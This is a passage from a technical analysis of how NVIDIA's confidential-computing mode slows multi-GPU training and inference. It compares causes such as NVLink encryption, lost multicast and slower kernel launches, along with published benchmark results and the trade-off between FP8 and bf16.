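The upper estimate for bandwidth comes from the all-reduce test. At 185 GB/s, 917 GB takes 5.0 seconds, and an 18.6% increase adds 0.9 seconds. The lower estimate comes from the direct copies. In a ring of eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 × 917 = 1,605 GB, which takes 2.1 seconds at 764 GB/s and 2.4 seconds at 673 GB/s, a difference of 0.3 seconds.

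Losing multicast could matter more than encryption, because the GPUs then have to send more data. When the switch does the addition, each GPU sends 1.125 × 917 = 1,032 GB, which takes 1.35 seconds at full link speed. A ring takes 2.1 seconds, before any loss of bandwidth. The paper confirms that CC mode blocks multicast on the B200s, but doesn't say whether the training runs without CC mode used it. The 185 GB/s all-reduce may also have used it, in which case the upper estimate for bandwidth already includes part of this slowdown.

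The fixed delay is too small to explain much. Processing 4,096 tokens at a time splits the step into about 68 small batches with 200 all-reduces each. A delay of 10 to 15 microseconds on each of these 13,600 all-reduces adds no more than about 0.2 seconds. If the program handles more tokens at once, the total delay is even smaller.

Slow launches could account for all 1.85 seconds only if they left the GPU waiting about 67,000 times, assuming that CC mode adds 27.5 microseconds each time. A step of this size could contain that many launches, but most would happen while the GPU was still busy with earlier, long kernels. Asad and Grunseid found that GPU utilization during training was the same in both modes. In one of their inference tests, a blocked copy left the GPU idle and utilization fell from 74% to 57%. If slow launches had left the GPU idle for long during training, utilization should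 have fallen there too.

Utilization figures can't be used to distinguish between the remaining causes, because a GPU counts as busy throughout a collective, whether it is encrypting data, adding numbers or waiting for another GPU. Asad and Grunseid are therefore probably right that most of the added time in the bf16 run went to communication, but they have not shown that encryption was the reason. Running the same model with both CC mode and multicast turned off would separate the effect of encryption from that of losing multicast, and NCCL has a setting to turn multicast off.

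#### What slowed the H200 and B300 runs

The same reasoning gives a different answer for the 22% increase in Verma and Drean's runs. NVLink encryption isn't a factor on the H200s, and the lost bandwidth explains at most 6.4%. If a sharded run on an 80-layer model uses three collectives per layer for each batch, the fixed delay adds at most 3.6 ms across all 240. That could explain the increase only if a full fine-tuning step for a large model took less than 20 ms.

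That leaves the traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, including slower kernel launches, as the most likely source. Reading the loss or loading a batch may also have blocked the main thread. If each kernel ran for 18.3 microseconds on the B300, slower launches alone could explain the 42% increase for LoRA. Without CC mode, each 7.4-microsecond launch would finish while the previous kernel was still running, but in CC mode the GPU would have to wait for each 26-microsecond launch. Many of LoRA's small kernels could be that short, but Verma and Drean don't publish launch counts or step times that could confirm this.

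Multicast may have contributed on the B300s. It helps less with sharding than with tensor parallelism, because sharding requires every GPU to receive the full weights of each layer, however the switch copies them.

Slower GPU memory access could be a smaller factor. Yin and Wang found that bf16 matrix multiplication on a B300 kept 99.8% of its speed in CC mode, but a memory test on 1 GiB of data kept only 91.2%. They treat GPU memory as nearly unaffected, and the test may have included some launch overhead. If memory access does slow down this much, kernels that mainly read and write data, such as the optimizer's, would take up to 9.6% longer. If such kernels fill a quarter of a step, the step would take up to 2.4% longer.

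#### What inference adds to the dispute

Inference results show that the division of work among GPUs can change the overhead a great deal. Reading a long prompt resembles the forward pass of training, since the GPUs process many tokens at once. Asad and Grunseid increased the prompt length from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens in two set-ups:

| Set-up | Throughput loss, 4,000 tokens | Throughput loss, 32,000 tokens |
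|---|---|---|
| Four GPUs, tensor parallelism for the attention layers | 9.0% | 14.5% |
| Eight GPUs, no tensor parallelism | 11.1% | 1.9% |

Longer prompts add all-reduce traffic under tensor parallelism, whereas without it they add arithmetic, which makes a nearly fixed overhead a smaller share of the run time. The two set-ups ran different models, so the comparison is not exact, but the opposite trends are hard to explain by kernel launches alone.

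Verma and Drean tested Kimi K2.6 on B300s with the model split four ways and eight ways. With one request at a time, the four-way split kept 59% of its speed in CC mode and the eight-way split kept 46%. With 128 requests at a time, the figures were 73% and 68%.

For training, this suggests using no more tensor parallelism than the model needs. The 41-billion-parameter model has a training state of 656 GB, or 82 GB per GPU if eight GPUs share it evenly. Sharded parallelism could therefore fit it on eight B200s without tensor parallelism, although its weights and gradients would still have to cross NVLink. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods in CC mode.

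In Confidential.ai's training tests, the overhead was 13.3% with tensor parallelism and 11.1% with expert parallelism. That difference is smaller than inference results would suggest, even though expert parallelism can't benefit much from multicast. The mixture-of-experts step was much shorter, at 2.16 seconds, so launches and other fixed overheads may have taken up a larger share of it.

### Should a confidential run avoid FP8?

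FP8 halves the size of the numbers in matrix multiplications and lets the GPU process them faster. Transformer Engine first scales the values to fit the format's narrow range. Asad and Grunseid used delayed scaling, which chooses the scale from the largest values in earlier passes. Finding those values and converting between formats adds work.

They recommend bf16 for confidential training on eight GPUs, because the FP8 run lost more speed in CC mode.

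| Format | Step without CC mode | Step in CC mode | Time that CC mode adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.85 s |
| FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 3.5 s |

But even without CC mode, FP8 was 4% slower than bf16, so a customer would have had no reason to use it for this model with CC mode on or off. The result is weak evidence about training runs in which FP8 is faster than bf16, as intended.

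Asad and Grunseid say the overhead is higher because FP8 speeds up arithmetic but leaves the traffic between GPUs unchanged, so communication takes up a larger share of a shorter step. But the FP8 step was not shorter, and unchanged traffic should have added about the same 1.85 seconds in both formats. The other 1.65 seconds must come from something that FP8 introduced or changed.

The extra scaling and conversion kernels are one possible cause of the 1.65 seconds, since each needs a launch. Slow launches would account for that time if the GPU had to wait for about 60,000 more of them per step. With 68 small batches and 50 layers, that is about 18 more kernels per layer in each batch, which seems high but not impossible. GPUs that share a layer may also have to use a common scale, and synchronizing it adds small collectives with a fixed delay. No published trace of the run shows which of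 these happened.

FP8 could still be the better choice in CC mode if it speeds up training enough. If CC mode always adds 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step, FP8 is faster than bf16, which takes 15.8 seconds per step in CC mode, whenever the FP8 step takes less than 12.3 seconds without CC mode. That is 12% less than the bf16 step takes without CC mode. For example, if FP8 made the step 1.3 times as fast, it would take 10.7 seconds without CC mode and 14.2 seconds with it.

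Customers can choose between the two formats with a short test of both in CC mode, comparing step times and checking that the model learns equally well. Step times are a better guide than percentage overhead because a format with a larger percentage overhead can still finish sooner.

### NVIDIA's figures and the Kimi K2 work

NVIDIA has not published comparable training results. Verma and Drean note that NVIDIA promises "nearly identical throughput" in CC mode in its technical brief for Blackwell but gives no supporting measurements. The benchmarks NVIDIA released in 2026 cover inference with Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, on a B300 machine. CC mode reduced throughput per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

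Those figures are a poor guide to training. NVIDIA used a version of the inference program SGLang with changes for CC mode, including a separate thread for copies back to the CPU and wider use of CUDA graphs. Tinfoil's and Confidential.ai's articles describe no similar changes to the training software. NVIDIA also left off SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up collectives, partly through multicast, in the run without CC mode. The comparison may therefore understate how much speed a customer loses by turning CC mode on.

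NVIDIA lists two sources of overhead on Blackwell: slower submission of work to the GPU and lower CPU-to-GPU bandwidth. It does not list NVLink encryption. This fits the explanation for Tinfoil's training runs better than it fits Confidential.ai's claim, but NVIDIA was writing about inference, where GPUs often receive many small commands.

Verma and Drean say they measured the CC overhead when Tinfoil and Workshop Labs post-trained Kimi K2-Thinking, but they give no result. Workshop Labs is a commercial partner of Tinfoil. According to Tinfoil (2026), it runs its multi-GPU training jobs on Tinfoil's product so that customers can fine-tune open models on private data that even Workshop Labs can't read.

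The job probably ran on one machine with eight Hopper GPUs, the set-up that Protected PCIe mode covers. In a Hacker News discussion that addiefoote8 started, Workshop Labs staff said their software for fine-tuning Kimi K2-Thinking was 50 times faster on relatively small GPU set-ups, apparently compared with existing open-source code. That speed-up doesn't show how much CC mode slows the job. Measuring that would require running the same job with CC mode on and off, and no such comparison appears to be public.
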